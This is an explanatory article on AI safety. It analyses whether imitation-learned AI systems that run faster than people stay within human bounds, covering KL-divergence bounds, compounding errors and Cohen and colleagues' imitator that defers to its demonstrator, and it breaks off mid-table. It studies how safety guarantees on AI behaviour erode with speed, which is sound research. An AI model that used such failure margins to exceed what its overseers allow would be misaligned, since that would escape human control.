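# Per-Step and Per-Outcome Human-Boundedness in AI Systems That Run Faster Than People

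## What does it mean to call an AI system human-bounded?

An AI system is human-bounded if what it does stays within the range of what people do. This matters for AI safety because institutions have long experience with human abilities and mistakes, so a human-bounded system should be easier to predict and control. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the AI company Conjecture, bases a research programme on this hope and aims to build systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good ...".

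However, "what it does" can refer to each single action or to the result of a long run of actions. If the system works faster than a person, comparing their results also depends on whether the person gets as many actions as the system or only as much time. A system can be human-bounded on one of these readings and far outside human range on another.

### Policies, steps and subjective time

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, write it as $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$, where $a_t$ is the action at time $t$ and $h_{<t}$ is the history of earlier actions and observations. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation, given the history and the latest action. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability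 of every event that can happen over a run, so two policies can differ in their choices, their results, or both. A person counts as a policy in this sense, because the same person put in the same situation many times would give some responses more often than others.

In imitation learning, a system (the imitator) learns to copy the behaviour of a person (the demonstrator). A step is the unit of behaviour used to compare them, such as a token (a word or piece of a word, which a language model produces one at a time), a keystroke, a chess move or a second of work.

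Steps in this formalism have an order but no duration, so the same policy in the same environment produces the same events with the same probabilities whether a step takes a second or a millisecond. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) makes this point about agents in general. If an agent and its environment speed up at the same rate, and no external clock measures absolute time, "there is no net effect at all". Outside the formalism, there is an external clock. Offices close, other people take time to answer, and a calendar year is the same length for a fast system as for a slow one.

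The speed-up factor is the number of seconds of human-equivalent thinking that a system does in one second of clock time. Subjective time measures how much of that thinking the system has done, so a system with a speed-up factor of 1,000 goes through 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes hypothetical fast AIs that work on a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of consecutive human lifetimes.

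In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a speed superintelligence, a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster" (quoted in Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*). He distinguishes it from collective superintelligence, which is made up of many smaller intellects, and from quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. His simplest example is an emulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon (passage reproduced in Milan, 2024, *On the potential of superfast minds*).

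A 1,000-fold speed-up is well below one estimate of what hardware could allow. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book on superhuman AI, argues that a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a brain. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, so the estimate holds even if the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in a row. This is an argument about what physics permits, not a measurement of any existing system, and it relies on a guess that a thousand operations in series are enough.

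Suppose an AI system imitates a careful software engineer, and each step is one second of her work. If the imitation runs around the clock at 1,000 times human speed for a calendar year, or about $3.15 \times 10^7$ seconds, it takes about $3.15 \times 10^{10}$ steps. The engineer works 2,000 hours a year, so she takes 7.2 million steps in that time. She would need nearly 4,400 years, or about 110 forty-year careers, to take as many steps as the imitation.

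### Three bounds

A per-step bound limits how far each single action may differ from what the demonstrator would do in the same situation. A common measure of the difference is the KL divergence, which for one history $h$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^i(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,\pi^d(\cdot\mid h)\big)=\sum_a \pi^i(a\mid h)\,\ln\frac{\pi^i(a\mid h)}{\pi^d(a\mid h)},$$

with $\pi^i$ for the imitator and $\pi^d$ for the demonstrator. Its unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when both policies give every action the same probability, and infinite as soon as the imitator might do something that the demonstrator never would. A per-step bound with tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the condition

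$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^i(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,\pi^d(\cdot\mid h)\big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every history } h.$$

The informal claim that a system does only things a person might do is much weaker. It requires only that the divergence be finite.

A step-matched outcome bound concerns results. Let $E$ be some event, such as a serious data loss or a finished product, and write $P^{\pi}_{n}(E)$ for the probability that $E$ happens within $n$ steps when policy $\pi$ acts. For a run of $T$ steps the bound is

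$$P^{\pi^i}_{T}(E)\le f\big(P^{\pi^d}_{T}(E)\big),$$

where $f$ is a fixed function that stays small when its input is small. In the tightest case $f(p)=p$. An event that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge must then stay unlikely with the imitator in charge. Cohen and colleagues prove a bound of this shape for an imitator that can hand a decision back to the demonstrator. In the running example the right-hand side describes the engineer at work for $3.15 \times 10^{10}$ steps, a thousand years without sleep. No such person exists, so the comparison is with a mathematical extension of her far past any human lifespan.

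A clock-matched outcome bound compares the system with a person who acts in real time until the same date. If the demonstrator takes one step per second and the imitator's speed-up factor is $s$, then after $C$ seconds of clock time the bound is

$$P^{\pi^i}_{sC}(E)\le f\big(P^{\pi^d}_{C}(E)\big).$$

The left-hand side still has $3.15 \times 10^{10}$ steps for the engineer and her imitation, while the right-hand side has $3.15 \times 10^7$, or $7.2 \times 10^6$ if she works only office hours.

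The per-step bound and the step-matched one differ because errors accumulate. A tolerance that looks negligible at one step can matter over the more than thirty billion steps in the engineer's example. An imitation that departs from her behaviour once in a billion steps does so about thirty times in the year, and any of those departures can lead to situations that she never faced and the imitation never saw her handle.

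Even a perfect imitation of an engineer can satisfy the step-matched bound and break the clock-matched one if it runs faster than she does. Suppose a company has a hundred million lines of code and the engineer reads one line a second. She would need about fourteen working years to read all of it, while the imitation finishes in 28 hours. Each step of the imitation's reading is ordinary engineer's work, and an engineer who took as many steps would also have finished, so the per-step and step-matched bounds both hold. The clock-matched bound fails because the probability that one worker has read the entire code base by the end of the year is zero for her and close to one for the imitation. The two outcome bounds coincide when the imitation runs at her speed and works the same hours.

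Hutter makes nearly the same distinction, between an agent's performance per unit of real time and its performance per unit of its own subjective time. He asks whether the faster of two agents with identical behaviour is more intelligent, but concludes only that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. A safety argument can leave that question open as long as it specifies which unit of time it uses.

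### Four cases

Neither a per-step bound nor a clock-matched bound implies the other. Two versions of the engineer's imitation and two kinds of chess program cover all the combinations:

| System | Single steps within the human range? | Results by a given date within the human range? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the engineer at human speed | Yes | Yes |
| The same imitation at 1,000 times human speed | Yes | No |
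| Chess engine weakened to club strength | No | Yes |
| AlphaZero | No | No |

The imitation at human speed earns both yeses only if its errors stay small over the run and it works the same hours as the engineer. If it runs day and night, it works more than four times as long as she does. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes a real system close to this case, a chess model named Allie trained on 91 million games between people on the website Lichess. Without searching through future moves, Allie predicts the human's move 55.7% of the time. Versions of Allie played 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. The best version's strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 points on the Elo scale, which runs from about 500 for beginners to about 3,000 for top professionals.

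Running the engineer's imitation a thousand times faster does not change any single step, so any evidence that supported the per-step bound still supports it. But that evidence does not establish a bound on the results by a given date, as in the example of the hundred million lines.

A weakened chess engine is the reverse case. Strong engines have beaten the best human players for two decades, and websites that offer a computer opponent usually limit how many moves ahead the engine can search, until it wins and loses about as often as an amateur. Such an engine is human-bounded when measured by games won under a chess clock, but its individual moves are not. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested fifteen versions of Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, limited to search depths from 1 to 15, on roughly half a million positions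 from human games in each of nine rating bands. The versions picked the move the person had played between 33% and 41% of the time. Every version also predicted stronger amateurs better than weaker ones, whereas a model of a weak player should do the opposite. Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* compares the result to regular Stockfish play with a lot of noise mixed in. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes an amateur's experience of playing such an engine, which gives away a piece early on and then plays like a grandmaster for the rest of the game.

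The percentage of matching moves is a crude measure. People of the same strength disagree, and the same person may choose differently on meeting a position twice, so no system could score 100%. It also doesn't show whether the missed moves were ones that no human would play. The useful comparison is with a program built to copy people, such as Maia, from McIlroy-Young and colleagues. Maia is a family of nine models, each trained on 12 million games from one rating band, that matched between 46% and 53% of moves. The gap between a weakened engine and a real imitation is therefore large but not enormous, and the argument rests partly on the anecdote about the sacrificed piece. One such move is enough to violate a KL bound if people at that level almost never make it.

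AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained through self-play, falls outside the human range both per step and per outcome. Zhang and colleagues put its strength far beyond that of the best human players and describe the moves of such engines as inscrutable even to experts. The per-step difference is a matter of degree, however. Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, matched up to 46% of human moves in tests by McIlroy-Young and colleagues, more than any version of Stockfish, and many commentators thought AlphaZero's style more human than that of other engines. Even among Stockfish versions, the strongest best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones. A program's strength is thus nearly unrelated to how human its individual moves are.

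A speed limit alone would also not bring a program like AlphaZero into the human range. Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose capping an AI's operations per second at the number a human brain performs, but they concede that a capped system could match people in speed and still be qualitatively superintelligent. Their proposal therefore assumes software limits as well.

### What counts as a step

None of the three bounds defines what counts as a step or who the person is, and changing either definition can change whether the same system counts as human-bounded.

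If a step is a single keystroke, the claim that a system does only what a person might do excludes almost nothing. An engineer might press any key next, so the source code of every program ever written consists of steps she might have taken.

The KL version is stricter because it takes probabilities into account, but it also loosens as the step shrinks, since the expected divergences of successive steps add up. A tolerance of 0.0001 nats per second allows 8.64 nats over the 86,400 seconds of a subjective day. A system would diverge by that much if every day it worked the way the engineer does on about one day in 5,600. If the step is a whole day's work, the same 0.0001 nats is a strict limit, because each day as a whole must be almost indistinguishable from one of hers. If the step is the entire run, a per-step bound is also a bound on outcomes.

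Large steps also have a drawback, because the comparison with people leaves out whatever happens within a step. In chess, the natural step is a move. AlphaZero examines tens of thousands to millions of positions before each move, while people in fast games often move in less than a second. Comparing only the moves misses this difference.

Zhang and colleagues therefore count a chess program as human-aligned only if it also resembles people in how long it spends on a move and when it resigns. By that standard, the imitation of the engineer would fail the per-step bound because it does in a millisecond what takes her a second. Cohen and colleagues' definitions leave duration out, and even Allie accounts for it only partly. Its designers set the amount of search by how many seconds a person would probably think, rather than by the seconds that pass, so that the result would not depend on the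 hardware. On a faster machine, Allie would make the same moves sooner.

The clock-matched bound depends on the choice of step because the speed-up factor does. The engineer's imitation may write code a thousand times faster than she does and still wait just as long for the same test suite to finish. If she spends a tenth of her day on waits that faster thinking can't shorten, the imitation's speed-up is 1,000 per line of code but only about 10 per finished day of work. Using 1,000 instead of 10 in the clock-matched bound overstates how far the system can get by a given date.

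### Which person

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that people differ so much in their ability at any kind of mental work that there is no such thing as "human level". In chess, each Maia model predicts moves best for players rated near those it learned from, so a move that is typical of a player rated 1100 may be untypical of one rated 1900. Models can also be fitted to one player's past games, and according to Microsoft Research, such models predicted up to 65% of that player's moves. Given 100 games by an unknown member of a group of 400, the fitted models identified the player 98% of the time. A system can therefore be close to people of a certain kind or to one particular person, and any definition of a per-step bound has to specify which.

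*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind framework that would score AI systems on ten cognitive faculties, such as memory and reasoning, against a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It distinguishes a system above the sample's median on all ten from one at the 99th percentile on all ten. Compared with the median, the careful engineer's code is outside the normal human range, because most adults cannot program. Hardly anyone is likely to be at the 99th percentile on every faculty. Similarly, if a per-step bound takes the best available person at each step, the composite may be better than anyone alive, although each step comes from a real person.

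Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring response speed separately from the ten faculties, partly because it depends on things like hardware and network connections. A system could therefore be average on all ten and still respond a thousand times faster than anyone in the sample.

A team is a third possible reference, and it changes the clock-matched bound most. A company with 5,000 engineers could get through the hundred million lines in under six hours if each of them read 20,000, compared with the imitation's 28 hours. But nobody in the company would have read all the lines, and some work requires one mind to have read everything. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, gives a smaller case. A person at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. Extra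 people help with work that divides into parallel parts, but they spend some of their effort on communication. So if the reference is a team, the bound has to include its size, and a single figure for total person-hours will overstate what the team can do on any task whose steps must follow one another.

### Ngo's time-based yardstick

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes measuring an AI system's general ability against people working for a fixed time. He calls a system a $t$-AGI, short for artificial general intelligence at time $t$, if on most cognitive tasks it beats most human experts who have time $t$ for the task. A one-second AGI has to answer trivia questions and recognise objects in images. A one-hour AGI has to handle exams, short articles and most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI has to found a startup or write a new operating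 system. A one-year AGI has to do basically everything, since Ngo thinks that longer projects almost always divide into parts that do not need the full context. He also defines a $(t,n)$-AGI, which beats any group of $n$ people who work together for time $t$. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a system that beats all eight billion people working for a year.

Ngo compares AI systems with experts because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks that "beating most humans" at coding or chess is hardly well defined. Burnell and colleagues instead include the general population in their sample. Ngo's choice is more informative for the engineer's imitation.

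The yardstick measures a system's results, regardless of how it reaches them. It sets a minimum for the system's ability, whereas a bound sets a maximum, but its negation can serve as a bound. If a system is not a one-year AGI, then on a good share of tasks it does not beat most experts who have a year.

The definition doesn't specify how long the AI runs, which matters for a system faster than people. Ngo sets aside running time and the number of copies because he expects the bottleneck to be whether a system can do a task at all. He expects a system that can do the task to almost always need only a negligible fraction of the world's computing power. That is reasonable for a forecast of abilities, but a clock-matched bound has to specify the running time. The natural choice is to give the system the same clock time $t$ as the experts.

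The engineer's imitation then does very well at short times, though none of its steps is better than hers. When an expert gets one second, the imitation gets almost seventeen subjective minutes, and when an expert gets an eight-hour working day, it gets eleven subjective months without a break. Its performance at long times is harder to judge. Ngo ranks systems by $t$ mainly because staying coherent over long periods is very difficult and people still struggle with it. In a calendar year the imitation gets a thousand subjective years, and nobody has ever seen an engineer, or a copy of one, stay on course for that long.

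## How fast do small errors at each step add up?

Suppose the engineer's imitation satisfies a per-step bound with a tolerance of $10^{-9}$ nats. An observer who watches one second of its work then gains, on average, at most a billionth of a nat of evidence that the work is the imitation's and not the engineer's. As this evidence accumulates over many seconds, the imitation's results can differ more from hers. At the engineer's own speed, this tolerance gives a useful limit on what can go wrong in a working year, but at 1,000 times her speed, it gives no limit after about eight months.

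### From one step to a whole run

A run of $T$ steps is a history $h$ of actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ and observations $o_1,\dots,o_T$. If $\mu$ is the environment, the probability of the run under a policy $\pi$ is

$$P^{\pi}_T(h)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})\,\mu(o_t\mid h_{<t},a_t).$$

Assume that the environment is fair, meaning that it responds to an action in the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator took it. The factors with $\mu$ are then the same for both policies and cancel when one probability is divided by the other. Taking the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

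$$\ln\frac{P^{\pi^i}_T(h)}{P^{\pi^d}_T(h)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{\pi^i(a_t\mid h_{<t})}{\pi^d(a_t\mid h_{<t})}.$$

Averaging both sides over the runs that the imitator produces gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\pi^i}_T\,\|\,P^{\pi^d}_T\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P^{\pi^i}_T}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^i(\cdot\mid h_{<t})\,\|\,\pi^d(\cdot\mid h_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

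The divergence of a whole run is the expected sum of the per-step divergences. If no step's divergence exceeds $\varepsilon$, the divergence of a run of $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$. The steps need not be independent, because each per-step divergence is conditional on everything that happened before it.

A safety argument usually needs a limit on the probability of some event $E$. Let $p$ be its probability in a run of the imitator and $q$ its probability in an equally long run of the demonstrator. Sorting all runs into two groups, those where $E$ happens and those where it doesn't, throws information away and so can only lower the divergence. This gives

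$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;T\varepsilon.$$

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, prove an inequality of this form for bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. For a given $q$ and $T$, the event's probability is at most the largest $p$ that satisfies the inequality.

### The engineer's year

Let $E$ be the deletion of the company's only copy of its customer database, and suppose the engineer would cause it with probability $10^{-9}$. Working at her speed for a 2,000-hour year, the imitation takes 7.2 million steps. The divergence is at most 0.0072 nats, so the inequality caps $p$ at about 0.06%. This cap is nearly 600,000 times her own probability, though still small.

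Pinsker's inequality, which is more familiar, bounds the difference directly. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that $2(p-q)^2$ is at most the divergence. For the same year, this gives a cap of 6%, which is a hundred times looser because the inequality doesn't account for the event being rare.

At 1,000 times human speed, the imitation completes those 7.2 million steps in two hours. The table covers its run for the rest of the calendar year, with $q$ held at $10^{-9}$. Holding $q$ fixed makes the bound look stronger than it is, because the engineer's own risk would grow over a longer run.

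| Clock time at 1,000 times human speed | Steps | Limit on the divergence (nats) | Cap on the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 7.2 million | 0.0072 | 0.06% |
| 1 day | 86 million | 0.086 | 0.6% |
| 30 days | 2.6 billion | 2.6 | 14.5% |
| 240 days | 20.7 billion | 20.7 | 100% |
| 1 year | 31.5 billion | 31.5 | 100% |

The cap disappears at 20.7 nats because that is $\ln(1/q)$, the smallest divergence at which an imitation could be certain to cause the event.

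The cap is only an upper bound, and most imitations within the tolerance would never delete anything. Losing the cap can still matter. Suppose that every second the engineer picks one of two equally good ways to write a line, each half the time. An imitation within the tolerance could pick the first way 50.002% of the time. Let $E$ be the event that the final tally favours the first way so heavily that her unbiased choices would produce such a tally only once in a billion runs. Over the year at human speed, the bias raises the probability of $E$ to about two in a billion, far below the cap. Over the accelerated year, the same bias at each step raises the probability to about 87%, and nobody would notice the bias by inspecting single steps.

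### What training measures

The per-step bound in this calculation has to hold for every history, and it weights the imitator's choices by how often the imitator makes them. Training instead compares the two policies in situations that the demonstrator got into, and it penalises the imitator for giving a low probability to something she did. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an imitator trained this way can be expected to have a small divergence only in the other direction, from the demonstrator to the imitator.

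Suppose the engineer would never delete the database, while the imitation deletes it with probability $10^{-9}$ at every step. The divergence from her to the imitation is a billionth of a nat per step, so the imitation would look almost perfect in training. But the divergence from the imitation to her is infinite. Over a year at human speed, the imitation has a 0.7% chance of deleting the database. Over the accelerated year, it almost certainly deletes it.

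The chain rule also holds in this direction, with the average taken over the demonstrator's runs. For an event that she almost never causes, the cap becomes $1-e^{-T\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average per-step divergence that training is meant to reduce. The imitation in the example reaches this cap exactly. At human speed, the cap is about twelve times the 0.06% given by the stronger bound.

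### One slip leads to another

Errors can also accumulate faster than linearly in $T$, depending on what is counted in a safety argument. An imitator trained on the engineer's records learns what she does in the situations she encounters. If it overwrites a configuration file that she would have left alone, it enters a situation that her records don't cover. Its next choice is then partly a guess, which makes a second error more likely.

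Covariate shift is a mismatch between the situations a policy meets in training and those it meets in use. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations it meets and actions it takes over time. Two policies that choose the same actions in almost all of the demonstrator's situations can still have very different occupancy measures. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how a small error moves a robot into a state that is unlikely in the demonstrations, where it makes further errors.

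*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical result. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and an imitator's choices differ from the demonstrator's at a rate $\delta$, measured in the situations the demonstrator encounters. Over $T$ steps, the imitator's expected total cost can exceed the demonstrator's by up to $T^2\delta$. The chance of a slip somewhere in the run is at most $T\delta$, and each step after a slip may cost as much as 1, which adds the second factor of $T$.

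Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that this growth does occur and cite an example by Kääriäinen. In effect, each symbol in a sequence depends on the one before, so one wrong symbol makes all later ones wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. With an error rate of one in 10,000 and a sequence of 1,000 symbols, a predictor that is always given the correct previous symbol makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per sequence, while one that must use its own previous output makes about 47.

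For the engineer's imitation with $\delta=10^{-9}$, the quadratic bound allows up to 51,840 costly steps in the year at human speed, a little over 14 hours of bad work. At 1,000 times that speed, the imitation takes a billion steps in less than 12 days. From that point on, the bound is at least as large as the number of steps taken, so it allows every step to be costly.

But the probability of a single event grows at most linearly with $T$. The two policies act identically until the first slip, so the imitator causes $E$ with probability at most $q+T\delta$. The quadratic bound therefore matters for arguments about total harm or the total quality of the work, but an argument about one catastrophe can use the linear bound.

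### Interactive correction

A natural remedy is to train the imitator on the situations it reaches by its own actions. Ross and colleagues do this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The imitator first learns from the demonstrator's records. It then acts on its own, and the demonstrator supplies the action she would have taken in each situation it reached. The imitator trains on the old records and the new answers together, and the cycle repeats.

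If the imitator's error rate in its own situations is $\delta$, its extra cost is at most $uT\delta$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the engineer could repair any slip within ten seconds, $u$ would be at most 10, and the bound for the accelerated year would be about 315 costly steps out of 31.5 billion. If a slip deletes the only copy of the database, the engineer can't repair it by taking over. In the worst case $u$ is as large as the rest of the run, and Ross and colleagues say that interaction then does not improve on the quadratic bound.

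Correction also takes the demonstrator's time. The guarantee for DAgger needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, and in each round the demonstrator says what they would do at each step of a $T$-step run. Doing this for a single accelerated year would take the engineer nearly 4,400 working years. She could answer for only a sample of steps, but a sample will rarely include slips that happen once in a billion steps. The method also assumes that the imitator can start over after each practice run. Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption, as the next section explains.

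### When plain copying is enough

For more than a decade the quadratic bound was the standard argument against plain copying, or behaviour cloning, in which an imitator only learns from recorded behaviour. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the problem lies in how the copying is scored. They use the logarithmic loss, which charges the imitator $\ln(1/\pi(a\mid h))$ for each action $a$ that the demonstrator took. It is the standard loss for training language models. If the demonstrator is deterministic and the imitator learns from $n$ recorded runs, then with probability at least $1-\beta$ its expected total payoff falls short of hers by at most

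$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\beta)}{n}.$$

$R$ is the largest total payoff a run can bring, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the imitator could have learned. The formula does not include the length of the run.

The proof avoids the problem of covariate shift by comparing whole runs, using the probability that the two policies disagree at least once. This probability is the same whichever policy is acting, since they face identical situations until they first disagree. Scoring whole runs also explains why the result doesn't contradict the chain rule. A fixed error per step still adds up, but the average error per step falls as the recordings get longer, because longer recordings contain more information about the demonstrator.

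The guarantee needs three conditions. The demonstrator's policy must be among those the imitator can learn. The total payoff must not grow with the length of the run. And the imitator must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, so that longer runs do not add more to learn. With a payoff of 1 for avoiding an event and 0 otherwise, $R$ is 1 and the result is a step-matched outcome bound. If every step can earn a payoff, the shortfall grows in proportion to the run length for a deterministic demonstrator.

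When a demonstrator's choices are random, as people's are, the guarantee generally improves only with $\sqrt n$. But the slowly shrinking part of the bound depends on how much the demonstrator's own payoff varies, which is tiny when the payoff records an event she almost never causes.

Foster and colleagues tested the result on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, varying the length of the task. The gap between imitator and expert stayed the same or narrowed slightly as tasks got longer. The gap also mostly didn't depend on length in small experiments with language generation, although those results were less clear-cut.

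The number of recorded runs, $n$, does not depend on run length, but each recording must be as long as the run to be covered, which is a problem for a system faster than its demonstrator. Suppose the imitator chooses among only a million policies, and the aim is to add at most one in a thousand to an event's probability, with 99% confidence. The formula then requires about 153,000 recorded runs. Covering a year at human speed would take about 153,000 working years from engineers who all behave alike. Covering the accelerated year is impossible, because each recording would have to contain 4,400 years of one engineer's work.

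The condition that the imitator can represent the demonstrator exactly is also hard to meet, since no practical model contains a perfect copy of a person. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study what happens without it, measuring error as a distance between the distributions of whole sequences. Training on the next token can produce a model whose error is larger than that of the best available model by a factor proportional to the sequence length. The same holds for any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token, including those of interactive methods. A different statistical method avoids this amplification but is impractical to compute. For a simplified kind of language model, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm avoids this amplification entirely.

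### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

Records of human work contain typos and lapses, and a company may want an AI to imitate an engineer without her mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model this with a demonstrator who acts as intended with probability $1-\eta$ at each step and otherwise acts at random according to a fixed rule. The imitator sees only the flawed behaviour but has to match the flawless version. For a run of $H$ steps, once $\eta$ exceeds roughly $1/H$, or one mistake per run, the number of recordings needed to learn from recordings alone grows as $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, which makes this approach infeasible for long runs.

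If the engineer makes one error per million seconds of work, or about one every seven working weeks, this factor is about 1,300 for the year at human speed and has more than 13,000 digits for the accelerated year.

If the imitator can ask the flawed demonstrator what she would do in the situations it reaches, the requirement falls, in general, to the square of the run length. It does not depend on run length at all if the flawless policy is deterministic and the demonstrator's mistakes are not too frequent or too concentrated on one action. In Sriraman and colleagues' experiments with modular addition and school mathematics problems, this interactive method clearly beat plain copying when the demonstrator was noisy and roughly matched it otherwise.

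This obstacle arises only if the safety argument compares the system with an idealised person. If "human-bounded" means bounded by the actual engineer, including her lapses, then her flawed behaviour is the target, and the guarantee of Foster and colleagues applies again, provided its conditions hold.

### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' guarantee relies on the imitation matching the person's choices exactly. An imitation of the engineer can do this because it chooses from a finite set of keys or tokens. A robot that copies a driver's steering chooses from a continuous range of angles and can only come close, so the guarantee gives no useful bound when the driver is deterministic.

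Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, $H$. In their worst cases, the learner's error in use is at least about $1.05^H$ times the error the best learner could reach on the demonstrator's data, up to a fixed ceiling. That factor passes a million after 284 steps. The errors can grow this way even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die out on their own.

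The proof uses two possible systems that look the same in the recordings. Copying the expert of one system destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not be imitation.

The result applies when the imitator doesn't know how the system responds, cannot practise in it and uses a simple policy, meaning one that reacts smoothly to the present state with at most a fixed amount of noise. More complex policies, including ones that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking), can avoid exponential error growth in this particular construction. Plain copying also works if the demonstrations cover the possible states widely enough. If the system is unstable, no method that relies on recordings alone avoids exponential growth.

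*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that an imitator's error can grow as $2^H$ even when its copying error stays within a standard limit. Chunking reduces this growth and leaves fewer decisions in a run. But having fewer decisions can't fully explain the reduction, because a policy that decides at every step and predicts the action from an earlier state achieves exactly the same reduction.

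Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analyses the controller that turns a robot's chosen positions into movement. The controller's settings amplify or damp the policy's errors in copying demonstrations, so the policy with the lowest validation error may not fail least often in use.

For robots, the risk depends on the per-step error, the run length, and how the surrounding system responds to small mistakes.

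### Stating the number of steps

Under the chain rule, if the demonstrator takes one step per second, a system with speed-up factor $s$ that runs for $C$ seconds of clock time has a divergence limit of $sC\varepsilon$. Doubling the speed therefore raises the limit as much as doubling the running time. Keeping the 0.06% cap on the database event over the accelerated year would require lowering the tolerance $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-9}$ to about $2.3\times10^{-13}$ nats per step.

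A per-step tolerance therefore means little unless we know how many steps the system will take. A promise to stay within a billionth of a nat of the engineer at each step gives protection for a working year at her pace, but for only two hours at 1,000 times that pace. At 10,000 times, the speed that the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* suggests for a digital mind, the protection lasts twelve minutes.

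## Can an imitation guarantee cover whole outcomes?

An imitation guarantee can cover whole outcomes in principle. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen and colleagues, describes an imitator that asks the demonstrator for help when it is unsure. The paper proves that if an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge is limited. The event can be anything that happens during a run, so the theorem covers outcomes as well as actions. But the limit is so loose that, even under generous assumptions, it rules out only events that the demonstrator would practically never cause.

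### Learning without restarts

DAgger needs restarts. A self-driving car can restart if its owner replaces it after every crash, but not if there is only one car. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client, and no simulation could anticipate everything that clients might want. The engineer's imitation has the same problem if it works on the company's live systems from the first day.

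Cohen and colleagues therefore let the imitator learn while it works, with no separate training phase. At each step, the imitator either picks the action or asks the demonstrator to pick it. The imitator may start out knowing nothing about the demonstrator. The environment and the demonstrator may both behave randomly and may react to anything in the history so far.

The theorem also needs no ceiling on how bad an event can be, whereas Foster and colleagues' guarantee depends on the largest payoff a run can bring. Cohen and colleagues argue that a ceiling misses how much more worrying it is for an event to go from one chance in a billion to 1% than from 1% to 2%, since people keep truly devastating events rare.

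### How the imitator picks an action

The imitator starts with a list $\Pi$ of models, each of which is a policy that the demonstrator might be following. The list can be infinite as long as its members can be numbered. It could contain every program that computes a policy in linear time, for example. Each model has a prior weight $w(\pi)>0$, and the weights add up to 1. Whenever the demonstrator picks an action, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

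$$w(\pi\mid h_{<t})\;\propto\; w(\pi)\prod_{k<t:\,q_k=1}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k}).$$

Here $q_k=1$ marks the steps where the demonstrator picked the action. The product leaves out the imitator's own actions because they are not evidence about the demonstrator.

The imitator then ranks the models by weight and keeps a top set. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The set therefore has at most $1/\alpha$ members. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the imitator more cautious, because it has to consider more models.

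For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, and takes the action with that probability. Since the models disagree, these minimums usually add up to less than 1. The imitator uses the remaining probability, $\theta$, to ask the demonstrator. Suppose the engineer's imitation has three models in its top set:

| Next action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Imitator's own probability |
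|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Commit the change | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
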